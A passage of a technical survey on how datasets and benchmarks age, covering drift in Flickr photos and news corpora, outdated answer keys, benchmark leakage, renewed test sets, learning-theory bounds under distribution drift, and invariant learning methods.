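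### Photographs uploaded over fourteen years

*Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, by Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues, gives a full drift matrix for ordinary photographs. They collected 951,176 images uploaded to Flickr between 2007 and 2020, covering 107 classes of animals, plants, vehicles, food and other things. They grouped the images into five two-year periods with a year's gap between them, then trained a separate classifier on each period and tested each one on all five.

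They asked a chatbot for lists of common things in nine subject areas and kept the classes with enough suitable photographs. Because they did not choose classes for showing a drop, they avoided the selection problem in WILDS and Wild-Time, but their method probably favours stable classes. Ranking classes by their number of images from 2020 would tend to remove objects that people had stopped photographing by then. The set of classes is also fixed, so no new kind of object can appear.

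Most of the classifiers used a frozen encoder, a pretrained network that stays unchanged while a small classifier learns from its outputs. With 200 training images per class and period, each encoder lost accuracy when the training and test periods differed:

| Encoder and its pretraining data | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, labelled images in 1,000 classes | 9.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, images without labels | 7.2% |
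| ViT-B/16, the larger ImageNet-21k collection | 6.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, images with captions | 5.5% |

In a separate comparison using the full training set, a smaller network trained from scratch varied most between periods.

Accuracy generally fell as the gap between the training and test periods grew, whether the test photographs were newer or older than the training ones. A classifier trained on photographs from 2019 and 2020 did worse on older photographs than on those from its training period. This is good evidence of a real shift, because the classifier should have done better on the older photographs if later ones were simply harder.

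Pégeot and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using DINOv2. The average loss on other periods was 3.8% with 200 images per class and 2.0% with 20. The smaller training set gave lower accuracy overall, but less of that accuracy depended on the period. Valavi and colleagues similarly concluded that larger text collections lose a greater share of their value with age.

The losses were larger for human-made objects than for animals and plants. Cars and laptops changed in design between 2007 and 2020, but lions looked much the same. Changes in the objects may not account for the whole difference, because cameras, Flickr's users and the way people framed their pictures also changed. Images are also dated by when they were uploaded, so some pictures with recent dates show vintage cars.

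## Whether a dataset can be built that does not age

The Flickr classifiers that Pégeot and colleagues trained lost less accuracy over the years on animals and plants than on manufactured objects. A dataset built entirely from material that barely changes would slow this kind of ageing, but it would not stop test questions from leaking into training data. Some of the worst leaks involve programming and arithmetic problems, whose answers never change.

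### A benchmark made of 2011 news

The One Billion Word Benchmark, released in 2013, consists of shuffled single sentences from news articles in a 2011 crawl. A model might therefore have to predict "Well, Dexter caught up with me" without any context about who Dexter was. Researchers were still using the benchmark years later as a general measure of how well a model had learned language.

In 2021, Ngo and colleagues tested the benchmark with three models of 128 million parameters, each trained on a random 10 GB of Common Crawl pages from 2013, 2016 or 2020. The newer the pages, the worse the model predicted the benchmark's sentences. For instance, a model trained on pages from 2020 predicts "Trump" after "President" more often than one trained on pages from 2013, and that prediction is usually wrong in news from 2011.

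The shuffling probably makes this worse. In *Mind the Gap*, a model predicted a new word far better the second time it appeared in an article, but a new word rarely appears twice in a single sentence.

Ngo and colleagues advise against building language-model benchmarks from news of one fixed date. They would use the One Billion Word Benchmark only to measure how well a model learns a fixed distribution when its training and test text both come from that distribution. The benchmark's age does no harm in this case because the training and test text are equally old.

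The experiment was small, with three models and one test set, and the results appear only as a graph. All three models were tested on the same sentences, so a harder test can't explain their order, but a different mix of pages in the training samples might. If the 2020 sample contained less news than the 2013 sample, the 2020 model would be worse at predicting news of any year, and Ngo and colleagues did not test the models on recent news to rule this out. Lazaridou and colleagues controlled for the type of text and found that models do worse on news from outside their training period, so the direction of the result is believable, though its size is much less certain.

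### Answer keys that fall behind

Jiang and colleagues found outdated answers to many of the time-sensitive questions in five factual benchmarks. They also report that two of the five, Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, passed 1,000 citations in 2024 alone. They conclude that newer models are more exposed to outdated answer keys. Judging by their figures, though, a model's knowledge seems to matter more than its release date, because a model loses marks to an outdated key only if it knows the new answer. GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, lost marks for up-to-date answers on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, while Llama 3.2 3B, a small model released two months later, lost them on only 9% to 11%.

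Medicine allows a cleaner test, because its guidelines have dates. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on current cancer guidelines. They tested it on SEER-Bench, a new set of cases that follows those guidelines, and on MedGUIDE, an older set. Since MedGUIDE came out, the guideline for one form of liver cancer had stayed the same, while the one for a form of lung cancer had changed drastically. These are the results for the best of the four question formats they used for training:

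| Questions | Answer key | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer, SEER-Bench | Current | 63.9% | 80.8% |
| Liver cancer, MedGUIDE | Still valid | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| Lung cancer, SEER-Bench | Current | 44.8% | 58.4% |
| Lung cancer, MedGUIDE | Largely outdated | 32.7% | 23.2% |

The update helped wherever the key was right. A developer who had only MedGUIDE's lung questions would have thrown the better model away.

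Some current models still score well against an outdated answer key. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no special training for the task, scored 82.1% and 85.1% on the same lung questions. They may have learned the earlier guidelines well or already seen the questions. Either way, a high score on those questions is no longer evidence that a model gives good medical advice.

New benchmarks have this problem too. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) contains 142 questions about the rules that Australian doctors must follow. For each question, Epstein recorded the sentence from the official source that supports the answer, and an automatic check confirmed that the sentence was still there. Even so, the answer key for a question on acute rheumatic fever did not match the current guideline, and Epstein corrected it only in October 2026, after testing 28 models.

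### The $50,000 line

A label can also go out of date while every answer in the dataset stays correct. UCI Adult contains data on 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to use facts such as age and education to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 papers that used the dataset to study algorithmic fairness, meaning whether models treat groups of people differently.

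In the 1994 survey, about 24% of people earned more than $50,000. In the replacement that Ding and colleagues built from a 2018 survey, about 37% did. The two surveys cover slightly different groups, but rising wages and prices presumably caused much of the change. A person with the same age, schooling and job had become more likely to earn more than $50,000, which is concept shift.

This makes it misleading to compare scores from the two years. The same kind of decision-tree model was right 86.4% of the time on the 1994 data and 80.8% on the 2018 data. But answering "no" for everyone would have scored about 76% in 1994 and 63% in 2018, so the model's lead over that guess grew from about 10 points to about 18.

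Some of UCI Adult's flaws do not come from its age. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women. Because so few people in those groups earned more than that, a simple model was right for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, compared with 85% of people overall. When Ding and colleagues lowered the threshold to around $25,000, making the model treat groups equally reduced its accuracy much more than it had at $50,000. Researchers who tested their methods only at $50,000 were therefore looking at an unusually easy case, and this would have been true even in 1994.

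The replacement keeps the $50,000 cutoff so that it can stand in for the original, but it also offers other cutoffs and five years of data, 2014 to 2018. Another new task, predicting long commutes, uses the 2018 median of 20 minutes as its cutoff. Setting the income cutoff at each year's median would keep the two labels balanced, but "high income" would then mean a different number of dollars each year. Anyone comparing years has to choose whether to hold fixed the dollar cutoff or the share of people above it.

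How fast such data ages also depends on what it is used for. A model trained on 2014 incomes became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap between racial groups in how often it predicted a high income hardly changed.

### Leaked questions

An outdated answer key tends to lower a current model's score, and a leaked one raises it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models that have only been pretrained) on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it answered. If it wrote out another full question from the same test set and its reference answer, they counted that question as leaked, because the input did not contain it.

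Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 80.1% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. In one HumanEval problem, it also reproduced the original's misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of the HumanEval problems and 0.8% of the GSM8K problems.

The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong. ERNIE's average benchmark score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models, while DeepSeek's fell by 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, because a model could probably have solved some leaked problems anyway. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.7, for example. It also misses any leak that the model paraphrases. The adjusted average is therefore more useful as a warning about the original score than as an estimate of skill.

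Leakage also affects agent tests with secret grading rules. The same researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a chorale harmonization task. It listed the permitted range of each of the four voices, which the hidden tests check but the instructions do not mention.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to leak than hard ones written by specialists, so a test's easier questions measure less and less as the test is used. If the answer key is also out of date, a model can score points by reciting answers that are no longer true.

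### A second ImageNet

A test set might also become less reliable through honest use. Researchers choose between designs by their scores on the same images year after year, and could end up with models that suit those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this effect in ImageNet, a photograph collection that had been a standard test for almost ten years. They repeated the original procedure to collect 10,000 new test images from Flickr.

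Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Write L for a model's error rate, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the distributions they came from. The difference in error then splits into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

A model's accuracy can differ between an old test set and a new one because models have been tuned to the old set, because the two sets come from different distributions, or by chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point of the difference.

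If tuning were the main cause, later models should have lost more, since their designers had more years of scores to learn from. They lost slightly less. On average,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

so each point gained on the old images was worth a little more than a point on the new ones, and the models stayed in nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse was an unlikely explanation, though they could not exclude an effect that cost every model the same amount.

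The more likely cause was how people had selected the images. For each photograph, the team recorded the share of paid workers who agreed that it showed the labeled object. The large drop in accuracy occurred on the main test set, where agreement averaged 73%. When the team used only the photographs with the highest agreement, averaging 93%, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original ImageNet. All the photographs came from the same pool and had correct labels.

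The team used only photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals, so age did not cause the drop. But anyone who renews an ageing test set has to repeat this kind of collection, and could see scores move by ten points even if the world has not changed.

### Choosing material that hardly dates

One way to keep a dataset from aging is to include only questions whose answers don't change. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) labelled 4,031 questions by how often their answers change and by whether that rate is steady. The second label matters because an answer can stay the same for years and then change every day, as the number of patients with a rare disease does in an epidemic.

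If a test uses only material that doesn't change, such as arithmetic and logic, its answer key stays correct and scores from different years are comparable. But the test then leaves out news, which is much of what makes language models age, so a model could score steadily on it while falling years behind on everything else. Stable questions can also leak into training data, as HumanEval and GSM8K show.

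A dataset can sometimes cover a changing subject without aging if its questions include the fact that may change. Epstein asked each question twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule. In 684 of the 791 cases where a model got at least one version wrong, it answered correctly only when given the rule. The version with the rule tests whether a model can apply a rule it is given, not whether it knows the policy. Its answer key would stay correct if Australian policy changed, because the old answer would still follow from the old rule.

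### Putting the date in the question

Another way to keep an answer key from going out of date is to ask about a stated time. OpenAI's SimpleQA, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), includes a question about who Meredith's partner is in season 13 of *Grey's Anatomy*. The question specifies the season because a later one could change the answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) does the same for claims. A checker receives "Alice is the CEO of Company X" with a reference time, such as January 2025, and judges whether the claim was true then.

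In the notation for dated distributions, this moves t from the subscript into the input:

P_t(y | x) = P(y | x, t)

When each question is paired with a date, the mix of questions and dates changes from year to year, but the answer to a given question for a given date stays the same. This turns what would have been concept shift into covariate shift, as people start to ask about dates that the test set doesn't cover.

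Dates can also make wrong answers more informative. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that name a guideline and its year. One option is the current recommendation and another is the one it replaced, so evaluators can distinguish outdated knowledge from other errors.

The main drawback is that people rarely say which date they are asking about. Someone who asks who runs a company wants today's answer, and a model can have learned who ran it in January 2025 and still give the wrong name now. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that models able to state the date from their instructions still used verb tenses that implied another year.

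A date also doesn't fix a dataset's other faults. SimpleQA had about 4,300 questions, and according to *HalluLens* (2025), Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of them. Within a year of SimpleQA's release, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) had cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing duplicates, rebalancing the topics and resolving cases where sources disagreed.

### Renewing the test

The third remedy is to replace parts of a test regularly as they age. FreshQA keeps its 600 questions and renews the answers. *FreshLLMs* (2023), the paper that introduced it, gives each question a date for its next review and excludes questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week. FreshQA directly tests whether a model is up to date, but people have to review the answers. *OKBench* (2025) compares FreshQA with other tests built from the news. RealTime QA takes about 30 questions a week from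 news quizzes, so it can add questions only as often as new quizzes appear. Daily Oracle automatically generates questions from current news every day, but they test prediction of future events rather than recall of past ones.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the questions as well, to guard against leaks. The team planned to renew about a sixth of its 1,000 questions each month, using sources such as recent mathematics competitions and news articles, so that the whole test would be replaced in roughly six months. They hold back each batch for a month before publishing it. To limit the work, they keep only the best or most popular 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard.

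*LiveBench* replaces its oldest and easiest tasks first, so a model's score will tend to fall from one version to the next even if the model has not changed. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release has a fixed set of tasks, which makes scores comparable within that release.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that even very recent public material may already have leaked, and that many fields have no steady supply of new questions. Bank loans are an extreme case. Hand's lender had to wait two years for loan outcomes, so a monthly test on new loans would need outcomes that do not exist yet.

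Small revisions to a benchmark can change scores as much as new questions can. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a corrected version of a 2024 benchmark of office tasks for AI agents. The corrections changed the wording or answer of 8% of the tasks and the grading of correct attempts on a few more. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one. Anyone who compared a 2026 model's score on the new version with GPT-4's original 49% would credit the newer model with eight points that came from the corrections.

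Running old models on the new version is a way to link its scores to the old ones. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends testing the same systems on both versions, and otherwise treating the two sets of scores as separate. One system may not be enough. Recht and colleagues also re-created CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the best model lost 2.9 points while the weakest lost 12.5. Correcting every score by the weakest model's loss would have made the best model's score wrong by almost ten points.

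Updating a benchmark changes the ranking of models less than it changes their scores. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which updates a benchmark of questions about images, found that the overall ranking stayed largely the same on the new version, although rankings for individual abilities matched less closely. But the ranking can be relied on to hold only if the models are about equally current and have memorized about equally little. Replacing MedGUIDE's lung questions with current ones reversed the order of Huang and colleagues' original and updated models, and removing leaked questions moved ERNIE from first to last.

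*FutureBench* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of questions alongside each new set and reporting the two results separately. The fixed set shows whether models have changed, and the new set shows how they handle recent material. This keeps results comparable over time, but it requires maintaining two tests, and the fixed one will gradually leak.

### The argument for robust algorithms instead

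None of these remedies produces a dataset that is stable, representative and free of upkeep all at once. It is tempting to conclude that researchers should work on the algorithms. Koh and colleagues took the losses in WILDS as evidence that the field needs new training methods, and Yao and colleagues hoped that Wild-Time would speed up the development of models that are robust over time. Neither paper argues against datasets designed to resist ageing. The stronger argument that does so is a reconstruction, and it runs as follows:

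1. The world keeps changing, and P_t changes with it.
2. Data from which everything that changes has gone no longer represents what people use models for.
3. A test set that does represent current use is overtaken sooner or later if it stays fixed.
4. So researchers should aim for algorithms that stay accurate on later data, and not for datasets that do not age.

The first premise is true of the world in general, but we can infer little from it about any one task. A model trained on older Amazon reviews lost at most 1.1 points of accuracy when rating newer ones, while accuracy on satellite images of Africa fell by almost 37 points.

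The second and third premises depend on what the data is for. A set of logic puzzles can show whether a model reasons well, as long as the puzzles stay out of training data, even though it can't show whether the model knows who the prime minister is. The One Billion Word Benchmark is still useful for the one purpose that Ngo and colleagues thought it suited. A renewed test can estimate how accurate a model is this month, even if its results can't be compared with last year's. The argument therefore counts only against datasets meant to represent current use indefinitely.

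Even research on robust algorithms needs fixed data from the past. Wild-Time tests whether a method trained on paper titles up to 2016 can cope with titles from 2017 to 2022, and the result will mean the same in ten years, provided no part of the model was trained on the later titles. Anyone who starts from a recent pretrained model would have to check this.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if researchers can also find algorithms of this kind. The shortcomings of datasets are not evidence that they can. Koh and colleagues themselves say that models cannot be expected to handle arbitrary shifts, and *Whyshift* stresses the shortcomings of robust learning algorithms and calls for a data-driven approach.

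## What theory can and cannot guarantee about future data

No training method can stay accurate under every possible change, because the same past can lead to futures in which opposite predictions are correct. To prove that a method will work, theorists must assume something about how the future resembles the past.

### Two futures with the same past

Suppose that, until now, every paper title containing the phrase "neural network attack" belonged to computer security. Two things could happen next:

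- Future A: every new title with this phrase belongs to security.
- Future B: every new title with this phrase belongs to machine learning.

The training data and the unlabeled new titles are the same in both futures. A model that tags a fraction *a* of the titles as security, and the rest as machine learning, has an error rate of 1 − *a* in future A and *a* in future B. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives an expected error of 1/2 in either future, and no amount of old data or computing power can improve on that guarantee. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, make the same point with an adversary who chooses at random whether the next correct answers are all 1 or all 0.

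This is a worst-case argument, so some methods can still do better than others in practice. If future A is much more likely than future B, a method designed for A will usually perform better. But the training data fits both futures equally well, so the choice of A has to rest on an assumption about the world.

### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what has to be small for a model trained on old data to do well on new data. Their result covers tasks with two labels. For any rule h in a class H of possible rules,

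new error of h ≤ old error of h + distance + λ.

The old error is how often h is wrong on data from the training period. Two rules in H may disagree at different rates on old and new inputs, and the distance is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of rules. λ is the sum of h*'s old and new errors, where h* is the rule in H that makes this sum smallest.

The proof takes three steps:

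1. The new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus how often h and h* disagree on new inputs.
2. They disagree on new inputs at most as often as on old inputs, plus the distance.
3. They disagree on old inputs at most as often as one or the other is wrong there, which is at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound.

In the example of the two futures, the titles look the same before and after, so the distance is zero. A rule that always answers "security" makes no errors on the old data. In future A, λ is 0. In future B it is 1, because any rule that is right about an old title is wrong about the same kind of title later. The futures differ only in λ, which nobody can measure without new labels.

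Standard training reduces the error on old data. The distance between old and new inputs is harder to reduce, but developers can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the best classifier of the required kind is wrong on 30% of the inputs from each period, the estimated distance is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it does no better than chance, the estimate is zero.

Some methods try to shrink the distance by converting inputs into features that look alike in both periods, but this can increase λ. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on old headlines, 80% of which are about politics. If its features have exactly the same distribution in the new period, it will tag 80% of new headlines as politics. If only 50% of the new headlines are about politics, it must get at least 30% wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label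 Shift* (2020) proves a general version of this trade-off and calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ.

A richer class of rules can lower λ, but it tends to increase the distance. For instance, if the rules can use the date, a single rule can give the right answers in both periods of future B. But the date also separates old inputs from new ones perfectly, so the distance rises to 1 and the bound becomes useless.

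The bound is loose even in better cases. Estimating the distance from samples requires an allowance for chance, which depends on the VC dimension d of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that the class's rules can label in every possible way. With d = 10, 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each period and 95% confidence, the allowance alone is about 0.57. A developer can use the bound to see which factors matter, but rarely to predict an error rate.

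### Why new inputs without labels are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that an algorithm with labelled old data but only unlabelled new inputs cannot, in general, cope with a large distance or a large λ. Standard training is enough when both are small, but if only one is small, any algorithm can fail, even under pure covariate shift. However much data the algorithm has, there are cases in which its error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

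Under covariate shift, P(y | x) stays constant, but this helps little when inputs don't repeat, unless similar inputs also tend to have the same label. In one published example, the inputs are points on a line. The old points lie at odd multiples of a tiny step and all have label 0. The new points lie at the even multiples between them and all have label 1. No point occurs in both periods, so no point changes its label, and covariate shift holds. But a rule that divides the line at a single cutoff, trained on the old points, gets almost all the new ones wrong. Photographs and headlines also rarely repeat exactly, so the same limitation applies to them.

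Another pair of examples concerns reweighting, in which developers give more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose old inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their label is 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 again above 0.9. The model must choose one cutoff and answer 1 below it and 0 above it. Standard training puts the cutoff at 0.7, which is wrong for 10% of old inputs. Now suppose all new inputs lie above 0.9:

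| Label of the new inputs | Error with standard training | Error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Still 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Now 0 | 0% | 100% |

Reweighting is right if the relationship between inputs and labels stayed the same, but badly wrong if it changed. Developers can't tell which happened until new labels arrive, because the data they have before then is the same in both cases.

Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even when stronger assumptions make success possible, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled new inputs, which are easy to collect. But a developer who trains a model today for use next year has no inputs from next year, and so cannot estimate in advance the distance between today's data and next year's.

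### How much history to use when change is slow

If the world changes slowly, recent examples still resemble the next one. Helmbold and Long compare the learner to Rip van Winkle, who slept for twenty years, and ask how long one can nap before losing touch with the world. In their model, the inputs always come from the same distribution and the labels contain no errors, but the correct rule changes slightly from one example to the next. *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (Bartlett, 1992) also considers the case where the joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs and labels changes over time.

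Suppose the joint distribution moves by at most D per example, meaning that no event's probability changes by more than D. A learner trains on the last n examples. Its excess error, compared with the best rule in the class for current data, has two parts. Having too little data costs about √(d/n), where d is again the VC dimension. Stale data costs up to about nD, because the distribution may have moved that far since the oldest example. Leaving out constant factors, the total is

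E(n) = √(d/n) + nD.

The best n is where the slope is zero:

−½ √d n^(−3/2) + D = 0, so n = (d / 4D²)^(1/3).

At this point the cost of too little data is exactly twice the cost of stale data, and the total is 3(dD/4)^(1/3), or about 1.9(dD)^(1/3). With d = 10 and D = 0.0001, the best n is about 630:

| Examples used | Too little data | Stale data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
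| 630 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

With 5,000 examples, the guarantee is worse than with 100. Without drift, the error term would keep shrinking as data accumulated, but here it can't go below 0.19, however long the history is. If D is ten times smaller, the best window grows to about 2,900 examples, but the total only falls by about half, to 0.09. Since D is the change per example, a developer can also reduce it by collecting labels faster.

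Late labels weaken the guarantee. If they arrive k examples late, the stale part of the bound becomes about (n + k)D. At Hand's bank, about 35,000 customers arrived during the wait for loan outcomes. Even at D = 0.0001, that delay would add 3.5 to a bound on an error that cannot exceed 1. Hand's old rules still had some value, so the worst case did not occur, but this theory could not have guaranteed that.

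Learners can tolerate faster drift when labels are noise-free. Helmbold and Long proved that a learner can keep its error below ε if the labeling rule changes by no more than a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)) per example. Their method ignores older examples and picks the rule that disagrees least with the most recent ones. For two common kinds of rule, they also showed that no algorithm can tolerate much faster drift. With noisy labels, the limit is ε³/d up to a logarithmic factor, as Barve and Long proved in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (1996). For ε = 0.1 and d = 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limits are 0.001 for clean labels and 0.0001 for noisy ones.

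Computing the best rule for a window can also be hard, and in general the time required grows exponentially. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies linear classifiers when each label has a limited chance of being wrong. With unlimited computing power, the excess error grows as D^(1/2). The paper's fast algorithm has an error term that grows as D^(1/3), and the paper gives evidence, based on an unproved conjecture, that no fast algorithm can do better. At D = 0.0001, ignoring other factors, the two terms are 0.01 and about 0.05.

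### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

The formula for n needs a value for D, which developers rarely have. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) gives an algorithm that chooses the window without knowing D. It compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r. If they differ by no more than chance would explain, it doubles the window to 2r and repeats the test. Otherwise it stops and keeps r.

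To make the comparison for a two-label task, the algorithm flips the labels of the newer r examples and looks for the rule with the lowest average error on all 2r. If nothing has changed, a rule that fits the older half will fail on the flipped half, and the lowest error stays near 1/2. If the correct answers have changed, one rule can fit both halves fairly well, and the error drops. An average error of 0.4, for example, gives a measured difference of 0.1.

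Mazzetto and Upfal proved that the resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, and that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. But the constants are large. Their bound multiplies the error term for too little data by 21, so at 630 examples in the case above it would exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. The algorithm may still choose a sensible window in practice.

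An adaptive window can also be much longer than the formula suggests. Mazzetto and Upfal describe labels that switch back and forth in two tiny regions, so that the distribution moves by D at almost every step but is never more than D from where it is now. Old data then remains useful indefinitely. The formula with nD assumes that every step moves the distribution further from the present, so using it means discarding most of the history. Useful data could be discarded for the same reason when the distribution is seasonal.

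Later papers apply the idea to other tasks. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) estimates the current frequencies of items such as words without needing a fixed list of them. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses an adaptive window to estimate a model's current error and choose among models by pairwise comparison. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) constructs ranges meant to contain the right answer a stated share of the time. When drift is bounded, the best window is about D^(−2/3) and the error about D^(1/3), as in the formula above with d held fixed. *Beyond Aggregate Drift* (2026) chooses separate windows for participants who train a model together, but notes that it does not provide an efficient method for unrestricted change under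 its weakest assumptions.

Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee applies only to the distribution at the time of the latest example. If the model stays in use without updates, its error can rise by up to D with each further example, which is one reason to retrain regularly. At D = 0.0001, the error can rise by up to 0.1 after 1,000 examples.

### Assumptions that make robustness possible

Robustness over time requires assuming that futures like B won't occur, or at least that they will arrive slowly or predictably. Three such assumptions are common, and they differ in how far past data can test them.

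The **stable mechanism** assumption is that some link between inputs and labels stays the same while everything else changes. The clinical experts who grouped the hospital's codes relied on it, as do training methods that look for stable features. Data with dates can refute the assumption by showing that the link changed in the past, but it can't prove that the link will last. The link behind Google Flu Trends passed its first test on later data but failed afterward. Knowing how the data arises, as the clinical experts did, may be better evidence than a long record.

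**Bounded drift** is the assumption that the distribution moves only a little at each step. Developers can compare past windows of data to see whether change has been slow, though with one example per step they often cannot estimate the rate. Slow change in the past does not rule out a large change at the next step, as the hospital's software switch and the pandemic both showed. The results above also assume that examples are independent, which is doubtful for malware from the same family or repeated visits by one patient. Monitoring can detect a violation after it happens, if labels arrive soon enough.

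The distribution may move far but follow a regular pattern that a model can learn. *Prospective Learning* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a label that is 1 with probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. A learner that ignores the step number is wrong half the time, while one that uses it can learn to alternate its answers and approach an error of 20%, the lowest possible. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) restates the general result that, under certain conditions, a learner that knows the time step can approach the lowest possible error for a finite family of processes.

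This is the easiest of the three assumptions to test, because developers can hold out the last few past periods and try to predict them. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) does this with artificial data that rotates 18 degrees per period. It trains on 15 periods and tests on the next five, by the last of which the data has rotated 90 degrees since training ended. The paper notes that real benchmarks usually lack such a known path. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) used real news, papers and photographs, and found that none of the methods they tried for combining or extrapolating past models consistently beat the latest model.

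Even a fully known pattern may not allow accurate predictions far ahead. In another of De Silva and colleagues' examples, a label switches between 0 and 1 with probability 0.9 at each step. Someone who knows this rule and the current label can predict the next label with 90% accuracy, but the best possible accuracy ten steps ahead is about 55%.

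## Training methods that use dates: stable features and continued trends

Developers who have dated examples from the past can use the dates in training. Invariant learning looks for features whose link to the label was the same in every past period, on the assumption that it will stay the same. Temporal domain generalization instead tracks how the best model changed from one period to the next and continues that change. In most tests on real data, invariant learning has done no better than standard training, which ignores dates. Temporal domain generalization methods make very few errors on artificial data with a regular trend. Their gains on real data have been smaller, and some of those gains come simply from giving recent examples more weight.

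### Learning what stays the same

Invariant learning needs training data divided into domains, which here are spans of years. Let R_e(f) be the average loss of a model f on domain e.

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss on the worst domain:

min_f max_e R_e(f)

At each step, GroupDRO measures the loss on every domain, gives more weight to those with high loss, and updates the model. No mixture of the domains can have a higher loss than the worst single domain. GroupDRO can therefore protect a model if the future is a new mixture of past periods, but not if it contains something that no past period did.

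CORAL, or correlation alignment, works on a network's features, the numbers its last layer uses to choose a label. It computes the mean μ_e and the covariance matrix C_e of the features in each domain, and penalizes differences between domains:

average loss + λ Σ (‖μ_e − μ_e′‖² + ‖C_e − C_e′‖²)

The sum runs over all pairs of domains, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Like other methods that make features similar across domains, CORAL can do harm when label frequencies change. Yao and colleagues report in their appendix that these frequencies change in every Wild-Time dataset.

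IRM, or invariant risk minimization, looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every domain. An exact solution is hard to compute, so Wild-Time uses a common approximation:

Σ_e [R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(s·f)/ds)²], with the derivative taken at s = 1

Multiplying the model's scores by s makes its predictions more or less confident. If changing the confidence would lower the loss on some domain, the derivative for that domain isn't zero, and the training objective adds a penalty.

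As an invented example, suppose the word "senator" points to the right headline category 90% of the time in every period, while "app" does so 99% of the time in an early period and 91% in a later one. Standard training relies more on "app" because it is right 95% of the time on average. But a model that is 95% confident whenever "app" appears is underconfident in the early period and overconfident in the later one, so IRM penalizes it but not a model that relies on "senator".

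The penalty has to be strong to change the outcome. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss per domain is about 0.20 when the model relies on "app" and about 0.33 when it relies on "senator", while the penalty on "app" is only about 0.014λ. IRM therefore selects "senator" only if λ is roughly 10 or more. Yao and colleagues set λ to 1 on every task. The right value depends on the data, but theirs may have been too low to remove many unstable features.

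LISA blends pairs of training examples that have the same label. If the two examples come from different domains, the blend blurs the differences between the domains and keeps the features that examples with that label share. The version in Wild-Time ignores domains and blends any two examples with the same label. A related method, mixup, blends examples with different labels and blends their labels too.

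### Windows of years as domains

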